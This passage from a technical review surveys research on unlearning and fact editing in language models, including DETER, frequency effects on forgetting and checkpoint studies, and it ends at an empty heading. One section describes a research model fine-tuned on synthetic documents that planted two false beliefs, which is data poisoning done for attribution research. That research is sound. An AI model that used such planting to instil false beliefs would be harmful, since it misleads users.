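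Making one is still expensive. The pretraining for Deep Ignorance cost $476,000, and Hubble took about 200,000 GPU-hours.

### Training against the topic

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether a model could become harder to teach a subject than a model that had never trained on it. They trained models with 113 million, 224 million, 521 million and 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, with medicine as the subject to suppress. A classifier ranked the pages by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked pages, which together made up 20 per cent of the tokens.

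DETER uses some of the removed text as a negative example. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent to make the most medical pages, those making up the top 5 per cent of the corpus, less probable. In its simplest form, the step is

θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ is the usual prediction loss on the medical text, and η is the current learning rate. The multiplier c was 5, or 3 for the largest model.

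The comparisons were filtering alone, filtering followed by RMU, and "token filtering", which hides medical words within documents instead of removing whole documents. The table shows results for the largest models. The first three columns of numbers give the change in loss relative to a model trained on unfiltered data. A higher loss means the model assigns lower probability to the text or the correct answers. The last column gives the amount of further training on medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model, relative to the amount needed after filtering alone.

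| Method | General text | Biology answers | Medical answers | Relearning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 1.0× |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 2.2× |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 1.5× |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 20.4× |

RMU did the most harm to medical answers but was easy to undo. DETER did slightly less harm to them, but its effect lasted far longer and it damaged biology less. DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 4, 13.5 and 20 times in the larger ones, while RMU's stayed between 1.3 and 1.5 times. The increase to 20 times is less certain because Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model.

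Of these models, the one trained with filtering alone is the closest to a clean model, and its loss on medical answers rose by 1.27. DETER and RMU raised the loss by more than three times that amount, making correct medical answers much less probable than they would be in a model that had hardly trained on medicine. That may be useful for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, but it differs from removing a text. RMU also started from the filtered model here, so this comparison doesn't test how well it removes medicine from a model that learned it normally.

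A smaller experiment shows that a large rise in loss can overstate how thoroughly text has been removed. In the main runs, Glarou and Jaggi kept separate optimiser states for ordinary training and suppression. When the two shared one state in the smallest model, the loss rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47 on medical text and by 25.60 instead of 0.57 on biology text. Nearly all of the extra loss on medical text disappeared within a few steps of further medical training, and the model was no harder to teach overall.

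The 20-fold figure also covers only how well a model predicts medical papers. On medical questions, the models with token filtering had caught up with DETER by the end of the longest tests at the two largest sizes. Even the largest DETER model needed medical text equal to only about 0.01 per cent of its pretraining tokens for relearning. Each model came from a single pretraining run, and Glarou and Jaggi don't claim that the trend extends to larger models or other subjects.

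Neither Deep Ignorance nor DETER tests the precision that Hubble's Keep set requires. Biology and medicine are related, but they are much easier to tell apart than two invented biographies. A method could pass these tests and still harm similar facts whenever it removes a single one.

### An Olmo 3 model with two planted beliefs

A cheaper way to make a pair is to add the target text to a finished model in a short period of further training. A researcher who publishes as siddharthmb did this with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. According to the model card, reproduced by the hosting company Friendli, the model trained twice on a mix of about 160 million tokens. Planted documents made up 4.9 per cent of the mix, and nearly all the rest came from Olmo 3's own training data. The run was small compared with the 5.93 trillion tokens that Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* lists for the original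 model.

The planted text included 8,000 synthetic documents for each of two false claims, taken from data for the "Believe It or Not" study. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, and the other was about invented Antarctic geology. After training, the model expressed these beliefs 65 and 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the base model. The mix also contained 1,500 paraphrases of 500 questions from GSM8K, a mathematics test, but these did not raise the model's score on it.

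The release was meant to test methods that trace a model's output back to the training documents responsible. It could also serve as a small unlearning test, with the original Olmo 3 as the reference. The original isn't an exact match, because it didn't go through the extra training on ordinary text. A second model trained on the same mix without the planted documents would be a better reference.

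This release deserves little weight as evidence. It is one run with one random seed, and the card doesn't describe the questions or give their number. The percentages would fit 40 questions per belief, which would give the 65 per cent figure a margin of error of about 15 points. Even the low end of that range is far above 5 per cent, so the documents probably did change the model's answers. However, the planted text came at the very end of training, and Hubble's timing runs suggest that text leaves its strongest trace then. Also, siddharthmb reports no attempt to correct the beliefs afterwards.

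## How a fact's frequency in the training data affects its removal

Hubble's unlearning test used biographies with either 256 copies or none, so it couldn't show whether text with fewer copies is easier to remove. Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on biographies of invented people, with ten times as many for some people as for others, and then tried to make the models forget these people. They also sorted real facts by how often they appeared in OLMo-7B's training text and tried to remove them from the model. Frequent facts were harder to remove in both experiments, but only the one with invented people can show that frequency was the reason.

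### Invented people at two frequencies

A program wrote biographies of 10,000 people. Each biography gives the person's birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, in that order, with one sentence for each. The program picked the details at random and had 50 wordings for each sentence. It also wrote six questions about each person.

Half of the people formed the retain set. About a sixth formed a "high-count" group, another sixth a "low-count" group, and the rest were used to measure side effects. Everyone had one biography in the training data except the high-count people, who had ten, each with newly drawn wording. The training data also included questions, but only about the retain set, so a model had to answer questions about anyone else using what it had learned from the biographies.

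Four GPT-2 models, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, were trained on this data for 100 passes, so even the "low-count" biographies appeared at least 100 times. By the end, the models completed nearly all the biographies correctly and scored about 80 per cent on questions about people outside the retain set. They learned the high-count biographies faster, but the final scores for the two groups were close.

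Krishnan and colleagues unlearned one kind of detail at a time, using only the questions. To remove employers, for example, they trained a model on one group's employer questions and used the retain set's employer questions to limit the damage. They then tested the model on the questions and on biographies that stopped just before the employer's name.

### The three unlearning losses

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Ordinary training makes −log π(y | x) as small as possible. The three forget losses are:

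- Gradient ascent: L = log π(y | x)
- SimNPO: L = −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log π(y | x) − γ)
- Refusal training: L = −log π("I don't know" | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, σ is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β and γ are settings.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Lowering the answer's probability from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent changes the loss by as much as lowering it from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

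SimNPO weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely, by an amount that depends on β. If p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and γ is 0, the push is proportional to 2pᵝ/(1 + pᵝ). When p falls from 100 to 1 per cent, the push falls to about 2 per cent of its original strength with β = 1, but only to about 77 per cent with β = 0.1. Krishnan and colleagues used 0.1 in the biography experiment and for two of the three sets of real facts. In those runs, SimNPO was similar to gradient ascent with an adjustment for length, so it's not surprising that the two gave similar results.

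Refusal training puts no direct pressure on the old answer, which loses probability only because "I don't know" gains it.

### Why questions fail and biographies survive

When Krishnan and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove employers from the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20 per cent at a similar pace for both groups. But the model kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy at completing biographies after unlearning the high-count group than after unlearning the low-count group. The same pattern appeared in the larger models and with SimNPO.

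The forget loss applies only to answers that follow a question, so training can reduce it by changing how the model responds to questions about these people without changing how it continues a biography. The biography prompt also provides more information, since it gives the person's birthday, birth city, university and major before it reaches the employer, and any of these might help the model retrieve the rest. For a high-count person, the model had learned to produce the employer after ten versions of that text, which presumably gave it more ways to retrieve the answer.

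Unlearning also had larger side effects on questions than on biographies. For people it neither targeted nor protected, accuracy fell by about 25 per cent on questions and about 10 per cent on biographies. Much of the damage was evidently to the ability to answer questions of that kind.

Refusal training was the exception to the frequency effect. Biography accuracy never fell below 98 per cent for either group, so there was no gap between them to measure. Krishnan and colleagues note that the phrase "I don't know" never appeared in the training data, and they think the models memorised it as a reply.

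Larger models kept more of the biographies for a given loss of question accuracy. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete removal gets harder with size, but the unlearning settings were also gentler for the larger models. The learning rate was 0.0002 for the two smaller models and 0.00008 for the two larger ones, and the retain weight (α) was 20 and 25, respectively. Each step therefore changed the larger models less and gave more weight to the retain set, which could explain some of the trend.

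The frequency effect doesn't have this problem, because both groups were tested in the same model with the same settings. The program picked every detail at random, so high-count people had no other advantage, such as fame or a better-known employer. The 20-point gap is therefore good causal evidence, but it doesn't show whether repetition or variety was responsible, because the high-count people had both more biographies and more wordings. The biography test also used newly drawn wordings, which may have favoured people whose training biographies came in ten versions.

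### Real facts in OLMo-7B

For the second experiment, Krishnan and colleagues used a version of OLMo-7B that Ai2 had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They chose facts about capitals, facts about book authors, and a mixture of relations from ZsRE, a Wikipedia-based question set. For each fact, they counted how often the subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, the model's pretraining text. They split each dataset into three buckets by count, then unlearned either the low or the high bucket and used the middle one as the retain set.

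| Dataset | Low-count example | High-count example | Median count, low | Median count, high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Aruba, Oranjestad | China, Beijing | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Book authors | *Deliver Us From Evil*, David Baldacci | *Twilight*, Stephenie Meyer | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| ZsRE | Publisher of *Pac-Man Pinball Advance*, Namco | Continent of Canada, North America | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

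The buckets are comparable only within a dataset. Aruba and its capital appear together 44,341 times. That count is in the low bucket for capitals but would be well into the high bucket for books. Some counts are also misleading. *Othello* is in the low bucket because Krishnan and colleagues searched for its full title, "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", which appears near Shakespeare's name only 128 times.

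OLMo forgot the low-count facts more thoroughly than the high-count ones for the same loss of general ability. Krishnan and colleagues report this across their experiments, and with OLMo it holds for refusal training too, perhaps because instruction tuning had already made refusals less new to the model. The evidence is weakest for books. In their plot captions, Krishnan and colleagues note an advantage for low-count books on one of the two tests with gradient ascent, on the other with refusal training, and on neither with SimNPO. Books also have the smallest ratio between the buckets, so a weaker effect there would fit the hypothesis.

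The comparison also has to measure the model's general ability, because a fact's frequency may affect that too. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) sorts a code model's sensitive training samples by how often they are duplicated, and finds that the number of duplicates changes how much ability the model loses when it unlearns the samples.

### Generated answers and probabilities

The two tests on OLMo measure forgetting differently. One gives the model a reworded question and compares the generated answer with the correct one. The other gives the model ten worked examples, then a question with its correct answer, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word.

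Tests of forgetting can disagree because a generated answer shows little about how probable the other answers were. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France from 98 per cent to 5 per cent, and "Lyon" rises to 6 per cent. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will now say Lyon and appear to have forgotten the fact. But it still gives Paris a far higher probability than almost any other city, and it may easily recognise the right answer when shown it.

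In cases where OLMo's generated answers about frequent facts got worse, its score on the true-or-false test stayed above 99 per cent of its starting level. However, the test is lenient because, as Krishnan and colleagues describe it, every target pair is correct, so a model that had come to prefer "True" in general would pass. Including incorrect pairs would rule out that explanation.

Measures of damage differed in the same way. OLMo got worse at answering general questions, especially without examples in the prompt, but its scores didn't fall on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, which compare the probabilities of given options. Those two tests alone would have made unlearning look harmless.

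Krishnan and colleagues also say that the disagreement between generation and probability gets worse as models grow. They tested OLMo at only one size, so this claim rests on the GPT-2 models. Both tests on those models scored generated text, so the gap that grew with model size was between two kinds of prompt, not between generation and probability.

The same disagreement appears when a model forgets a fact by accident. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on one fact after another. Even when a model answered a question wrongly after twenty later updates, the original fact was still detectable in its probabilities.

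### Other explanations for the OLMo result

China and Aruba were not assigned to their frequency buckets at random. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts how often 215 countries and territories appear in the training text of a later OLMo model. It finds that those mentioned more often tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of count and area. The OLMo experiment can't separate the effect of frequency from the effects of differences such as area.

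The ZsRE buckets also differ in the kinds of question they contain. For several of the most frequent facts, the answer is a continent. There are few continents to choose from, and a model could often infer the right one from other facts about the country. Other frequent facts have ordinary words as answers, such as "beer" and "news", while the answers in the low bucket include names such as Namco, Konami and FreeBSD. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) finds that gradient ascent affects proper nouns more than common nouns. In Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rose by an average of 0.0093 for proper nouns and 0.0040 for common ones. The type of answer could therefore explain some of the ZsRE gap. The capitals are a better test because they all involve one relation and every answer is a name.

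Varied wording is a less convincing explanation. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, using either one description or three paraphrases of each fact. Unlearning worked at least as well on the paraphrased facts in 44 of 48 comparisons. If that also holds for pretraining, the extra wordings in the biography experiment should have made facts about the high-count people easier to unlearn, and repetition must have outweighed that effect. But the paraphrased sets also contained more text per fact, so Wu and colleagues didn't fully separate variety from repetition either.

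The surrounding text had a clearer effect. When a passage mixed facts to remove with facts to keep, unlearning often removed both at about the same rate. It was more selective when the facts to remove filled whole passages, or when each fact had its own sentence. A famous fact probably shares its passages with many other facts, which could make it harder to remove without removing the others too.

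*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a shared training run that could support a better test of repetition. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted news articles into the training data once, 10 times or 100 times for use in future unlearning research. They inserted some articles whole, some as the same seven paragraphs each time, and some as different paragraphs in each copy.

Connections between facts may also confound the effect of frequency, since frequent entities tend to be involved in many facts. But the evidence suggests that connections make a fact more fragile. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), models recalled well-connected facts best before unlearning, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 between connectedness and recall. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, the correlation turned negative, and the best-connected facts were the least likely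 to survive. The paper's proposed explanation is that connected facts share weights, so each step against one also damages the others.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found similar fragility in facts that the edits did not target. They used LoRA to train four open-weight models on false answers, then tested the models on nearby facts they had previously answered correctly. The models were more likely to get a fact wrong if its answer also appears in many other facts.

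This is compatible with the OLMo result, because a common answer can belong to a rare fact. "France" is the answer to thousands of questions about villages that almost nobody writes about. Zhang and colleagues measured how common the answer was, whereas Krishnan and colleagues counted the subject and answer together. But Zhang and colleagues' finding makes connectedness an unlikely reason for frequent facts to resist removal. The pattern isn't universal, either. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) follows 43 gene-database codes that a model knew before fine-tuning. The model lost 24 of them, and their popularity in the corpus didn't predict which, although 43 facts are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

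### Popularity as a stand-in for frequency

Researchers who can't search a model's training text have to estimate a fact's frequency indirectly. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, used three measures of popularity: monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the subject's number of links in Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths between the subject and object in Wikidata. They then used ROME and MEMIT to edit facts from CounterFact.

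Efficacy stayed high for popular facts, but generalisation fell. On reworded prompts, ROME's success with the most popular facts was about 14 per cent below its average when popularity was measured by page views, 21 per cent by links and 9 per cent by paths. The figures for MEMIT were 11, 13 and 7 per cent. This resembles the biography experiment, in which both groups failed the trained questions and the effect of frequency appeared only with a different kind of prompt.

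However, the models may never have learned many of the unpopular facts. Even with worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B gave the original answer to only 57 per cent of the CounterFact prompts. Edits to popular facts were therefore more likely to replace an answer the model had already learned, while many edits to obscure facts only added one. Krishnan and colleagues' invented people avoid this confounder because the models had learned both groups about equally well.

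Popularity also correlated only weakly with what the model knew, at about 0.1 to 0.3 for most relations. One reason may be that page views are counted per person, not per fact. Boris Johnson's page has the same number of views whether the edit concerns his time as prime minister or his birth in New York, but the training text surely mentions the first far more often, a difference that corpus counts can capture.

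Counting a fact in a corpus other than the model's own training data gives only an estimate of how often the model saw it. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes its OLMo passages from OLMo's training data but its Llama 2 passages from a public substitute, and nobody outside Meta can confirm that Llama 2 trained on them. In Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo*, Krishnan says that studies like his are "either infeasible or irrelevant" without models like OLMo. Ma and colleagues' result and the OLMo result are still both correlations, though the OLMo result uses a much better measure of frequency.

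### Weight editing and corpus counts

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared the results of ROME, MEMIT or a similar method on a general-purpose model with how often each fact appears in that model's own training text. The closest study, *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (Yi, Lever and colleagues, 2025), counted the PubMed documents that mention both the subject and object of each fact. It tested models including BioMedLM and BioGPT-Large, which were trained mainly on PubMed.

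Their result seems to show the opposite, because edits worked slightly better on frequent facts. ROME's efficacy was about 98 per cent at every frequency, but its generalisation rose from 68.4 per cent for facts with fewer than 10 shared documents to 72.5 per cent for those with at least 1,000. MEMIT and in-context editing also improved by a few points.

The difference probably arises because Yi and colleagues inserted correct facts, so the training text supported the new answer. In unlearning, and in edits that replace a true answer with a false one, the training text supports the answer being removed. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) offers some informal support for this, because the edits that later fine-tuning erased in its examples tended to involve rarer terms. Yi and colleagues also found that 90.4 per cent of the rarest facts belonged to relations with several correct objects,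 such as the conditions associated with hypertension. A test that accepts only one of these objects will mark some correct answers wrong.

The evidence on in-context editing is more direct. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) gives Pythia models a false capital in the prompt and compares their answers with counts from the Pile. The models were more likely to give the real capital instead of the one in the prompt when the country was common in the training data. *LMEnt* (2025) also finds that in-context edits succeed most often when the subject and original answer rarely appear together in the training data.

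A researcher could run the missing test of weight editing on Hubble's models. They could use ROME to change one detail the model learned from each biography, comparing biographies with 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies in the training data and keeping only details that the model already gets right. Since Wei and colleagues assigned the copy counts at random, fame and connections couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

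## Editing the same model at successive training checkpoints

If models also become harder to correct as training goes on, an editing method's score depends partly on how long the test model trained.

Researchers have compared checkpoints from the same training run using in-context edits, new facts mixed into pretraining text, and fine-tuning. Most of the results suggest that facts are harder to correct at later checkpoints. But the learning rate usually falls during training, and few of the experiments separate its effect from the effect of longer training. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of checkpoints from the same run using ROME or MEMIT.

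### The LMEnt suite

*LMEnt* provides 12 models for tracing facts through training. They have 170 million, 600 million or 1 billion parameters and are all based on the OLMo 2 architecture. They trained on English Wikipedia, which comes to 3.6 billion tokens. The four models at each size went through this text one, two, four and six times, respectively, in a new order each time.

The team saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, about 4,000 in total. Each step covers about 33,000 tokens, so neighbouring checkpoints are about 33 million tokens apart, compared with 2.1 billion for most Pythia checkpoints.

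The models correctly answer only 7.4 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, compared with 8.7 per cent for Pythia 1.4B and 10.4 per cent for the first OLMo 1B. On questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text, they match those models at about 66 per cent, although they were trained on far less text.

### Finding mentions that string search misses

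String searches miss indirect mentions such as "the PM", and searches for shorter names also match other entities. *LMEnt* illustrates both problems with the article on Josh Allen, who plays football for the Buffalo Bills. The article sometimes calls the team "Buffalo" or "the team", but it also uses "Buffalo" for the city.

To tell these apart, the team labelled every mention with the entity's Wikidata identifier, using three sources:

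- hyperlinks that Wikipedia's editors had added
- an entity-linking program, which uses the context to match a name to a description of the right entity
- a coreference program, which groups expressions such as "the team" with the name they stand for

The programs processed whole articles before the team split them into training chunks, so a pronoun in one chunk can still be linked to a name in an earlier one. The models never trained on the labels. An index lists every chunk that mentions a given entity, and a chunk's position in the data gives the step at which the model trained on it.

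The team tested the index on 1,000 entities against four string searches. Two searched only for the entity's main name, and two also searched for its aliases. In each pair, one search was case-sensitive and the other ignored case. A language model judged the relevance of samples of the retrieved chunks. In these samples, the index had more relevant chunks for 66.3 to 80.4 per cent of entities, depending on the string search. These percentages don't show how many more mentions the index found.

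Adding aliases made string search worse because they brought in so much irrelevant text. As the methods retrieved more chunks, the share of relevant results stayed at or above 97 per cent for the index but fell to 84 per cent for one string search and 27 per cent for another. The string searches approximated infini-gram and WIMBD and did not use the tools themselves. The index also got little credit for coreference, because the judge often couldn't tell who a pronoun in an isolated chunk referred to.

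The number of chunks that mention both the subject and the answer tracked the models' accuracy better than Wikipedia page views did. Such counts would help frequency studies of larger models, but producing them would take a lot of computing time. Labelling Wikipedia took five days on eight GPUs. At that rate, the same GPUs would need more than 22 years to label the pretraining text of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

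### In-context edits during training

*LMEnt* ran its editing experiment on the 1-billion-parameter model trained on six passes through Wikipedia. It used PopQA questions that at least one tested checkpoint had answered correctly, with up to 50 false answers per question. Each false answer had to be of the same type as the true one and appear alongside the subject somewhere in the training text. For example, Rome would qualify as a false answer for the capital of France.

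The prompt stated the false fact and then began the same sentence again: "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The edit succeeded if the model continued with "Rome". No weights changed, so the experiment measures how far one sentence in the prompt overrides what the model has learned. It can't show whether ROME or fine-tuning would have worked.

The team grouped the edits by how many training steps had included the subject with the true answer and how many had included it with the false answer. Up to 10 steps counted as a weak association and 100 or more as a strong one.

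At the first checkpoint, after 10,000 steps, between 58 and 78 per cent of edits succeeded, depending on the group. After about one pass through the text, facts with a strongly associated true answer had become hard to override. For facts with a weakly associated true answer, the success rate fell after the first pass, partly recovered in the middle of training and fell again at the end.

The high success at the first checkpoint may have little to do with flexible knowledge. By then the model had gone through only about 9 per cent of Wikipedia once. It had probably not learned many of the facts, and it could have passed by copying the sentence in the prompt. Testing only facts that every checkpoint already gets right would show whether established knowledge becomes more rigid. The edit and the question also had identical wording, so the test did not measure generalisation.

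Edits also worked better when the false answer had rarely appeared with the subject in the training data, which is surprising if one expects a familiar pairing to be easier to edit in. One possible reason is that an entity can appear with the subject in 100 training steps only if the subject is fairly common. Edits with a strongly associated false answer therefore involve subjects that the model has probably learned better, which may make them harder to edit.

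### Prediction brittleness

How often the model's answer about a fact switched between right and wrong during training also predicted how well in-context edits worked on the finished model. *LMEnt* tested each fact at six checkpoints, starting about a third of the way through training, and calls the number of switches prediction brittleness. For example, a fact that the model got right, wrong, right, right, wrong and wrong switched three times. *LMEnt* left out facts that never switched.

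Edits succeeded more often on facts with more switches. A logistic regression gave a coefficient of 0.54 (p < 0.000001). If the unit is one switch, each additional switch multiplies the odds of success by about 1.7, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 63 per cent. A logistic regression on a single variable always fits a curve that only rises or only falls, so this one can't test whether success rises steadily with brittleness, although the paper treats it as confirmation. The p-value may also be too low if the regression treated dozens of edits to the same fact as independent.

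A likely explanation is that an answer switches when its probability is close to that of a rival answer, and even a small effect from the prompt can then change it. If so, the finished model's probabilities might predict editing success just as well, without earlier checkpoints.

### Adding invented facts to OLMo's pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, did change the weights, but they added new facts rather than replacing old ones. They resumed OLMo's pretraining from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the optimiser state and used OLMo's ordinary training text, with inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars.

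The model trained on 40 passages ten times in the same wording, on another 40 in ten different wordings, and on a final 40 only once. Repeats were 100 training steps apart. The tests used sentences from each passage, paraphrases of those sentences, and new sentences that required combining several parts of the passage.

Each exposure to a new fact quickly raised the log-probability of the right answer, which then declined until the next exposure. The rise was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but it was no larger at later checkpoints, so longer training had not made the model learn new facts faster.

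To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that remained t steps after its peak:

R(t) = (ℓ_t − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the answer. If ℓ rises from −8 to −5 and later falls to −6.5, R is 0.5. R fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of t. A decay constant of 0.25 means the model loses about a quarter of the original gain each time t grows tenfold.

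The table gives the decay constants for passages that the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on ten times in the same wording. The first set of runs kept each checkpoint at the learning rate it had reached in OLMo's schedule, while the second used the same constant rate for all three checkpoints.

| Test | Learning rate | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion | 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | OLMo's schedule | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
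| Exact sentence | Same for all | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Paraphrase | OLMo's schedule | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase | Same for all | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Combined information | OLMo's schedule | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Combined information | Same for all | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

When all checkpoints were trained at the same learning rate, the oldest forgot exact sentences faster than the others. On OLMo's own schedule, it seemed to forget more slowly, but its learning rate had fallen to 0.0001, from 0.00028 at the youngest checkpoint, so each later step changed the weights less. Without the constant-rate runs, a researcher would have attributed this slower forgetting to the model's age. The constant-rate runs also used smaller batches, so only comparisons along a row are safe.

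Extrapolating these lines suggests that the model at 500 billion tokens would lose the whole gain after about 100 billion more tokens, although the runs followed it for only about 6 billion. Hubble's timing runs, in which text from the first quarter of training left no measurable trace, are consistent with this. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the extrapolated loss of the whole gain came dozens of times sooner. Tests of whether an edit survives later training therefore need to match batch size as well as learning rate.

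### Knowledge entropy

In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found a clearer disadvantage for later checkpoints. They trained OLMo checkpoints on biomedical abstracts mixed with invented passages like those Chang and colleagues used. Later checkpoints learned less from the passages, and their scores on six general tests fell further. Checkpoints from around the middle of pretraining had the best overall results, because the earliest ones were still weak at language.

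Chang and colleagues measured the immediate gain from each exposure during ordinary pretraining, while Kim and colleagues measured what was left after a complete run on a new subject. Kim and colleagues' main runs also used a learning rate of 0.0004, which is four times the rate OLMo-7B had reached by 1.5 trillion tokens but only 1.4 times its rate at 170 billion, so later checkpoints went through a larger relative jump. They saw the same pattern at rates of 0.0001 and 0.001, so it doesn't depend on the specific rate used in the main runs.

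Their explanation concerns the second matrix of the feed-forward module, the one that ROME edits. The module's output is a weighted sum of that matrix's "memory vectors", with coefficients that depend on the input. Knowledge entropy measures how evenly a model uses these vectors. If cᵢ is the average absolute coefficient of vector i over a sample of text, then for one layer

pᵢ = cᵢ / Σₖ cₖ and H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

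and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum of H over its layers. A layer that used four vectors equally would have an entropy of 1.39. If one vector had 85 per cent of the total and the others 5 per cent each, it would be 0.59.

Knowledge entropy fell throughout pretraining in both OLMo sizes. Kim and colleagues argue that when a model relies on fewer vectors, new training keeps overwriting the same ones. Across checkpoints, entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96. These correlations are weak evidence that entropy caused either one, since anything else that changed steadily during training, including the learning rate, would probably correlate with both too.

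Kim and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the final checkpoint. They scaled up the weights that produce the lowest half of the coefficients, then repeated the training. The model learned more and forgot less, while weakening those coefficients further had the opposite effect. The checkpoint's age and past learning rate were the same in each case. But the altered model still did worse than a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, so low entropy can explain only part of the difference between the checkpoints.

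ROME might not have the same problem, because its formula protects heavily used directions and ordinary training does not. A model that concentrates its knowledge in fewer vectors might even leave more room for a ROME edit.

### Fine-tuning after long pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions and about 2 per cent worse on a science test. OLMo-7B showed no such reversal in the same setup at up to 3 trillion tokens.

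To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first, the gains from longer pretraining outweighed the extra damage, but with enough pretraining the damage could exceed the gains. Tuning the learning rate prevented this on some tasks but not others.

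They also analysed a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Suppose the network has width d, its next pattern has strength σ, and the noise has standard deviation γ. Learning that pattern changes the expected loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ

The σ² term is the benefit of learning the pattern, and the 2dγ²σ term is the damage from noise that acts on the pattern once it is learned. Once σ is smaller than 2dγ², further training makes the noisy network worse. For example, if 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength σ = 0.2 raises the loss by at least 0.06.

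For model editing, this suggests that specificity may decline as training continues even if efficacy doesn't, since a weight change of a given size would disturb more of a later checkpoint's knowledge. ROME's weight changes are far from random, so the size of this effect is hard to predict. *LMEnt* cites this work as consistent with the mid-training recovery in its own results, but sensitivity to weight changes can't explain why in-context edits became harder, because those edits don't change the weights.

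### Learning-rate decay

Springer and colleagues note that their OLMo checkpoints all came from one run and therefore differed in learning rate as well as in amount of pretraining. They removed this confounder from the small models by giving each its own learning-rate schedule that ended at zero. Sensitivity still grew with the amount of pretraining, so the final learning rate can't explain all of the effect.

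Other work shows that learning-rate decay matters too. SmolLM's developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) fine-tunes successive SmolLM checkpoints and finds that forgetting increases suddenly exactly where the decay began. Longer training alone is unlikely to cause such a sudden increase, but developers often change the training text at the same stage, which could contribute.

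Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, avoided that problem by training models on the same text with and without decay. The models trained without decay predicted text slightly worse but scored higher after instruction tuning. They beat the best schedule with decay by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 8 billion. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the difference was 0.7 points.

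These gains are small, and the tests covered instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness, but not the correction of chosen facts. Yano and colleagues attribute the gains to sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move from their current values. Decay made the 1-billion-parameter model two to three times sharper. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also finds that models with 60 million parameters lose less of their earlier abilities when they learn code if the decay period is shorter.

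The *LMEnt* experiment has the same confounder, because the learning rate fell along a cosine curve. *LMEnt* also tracked learning separately and found that the model gained the largest share of new facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the rate was lowest. In-context edits may therefore become harder late in training partly because the model has learned the original answers better.

### Separating decay from age

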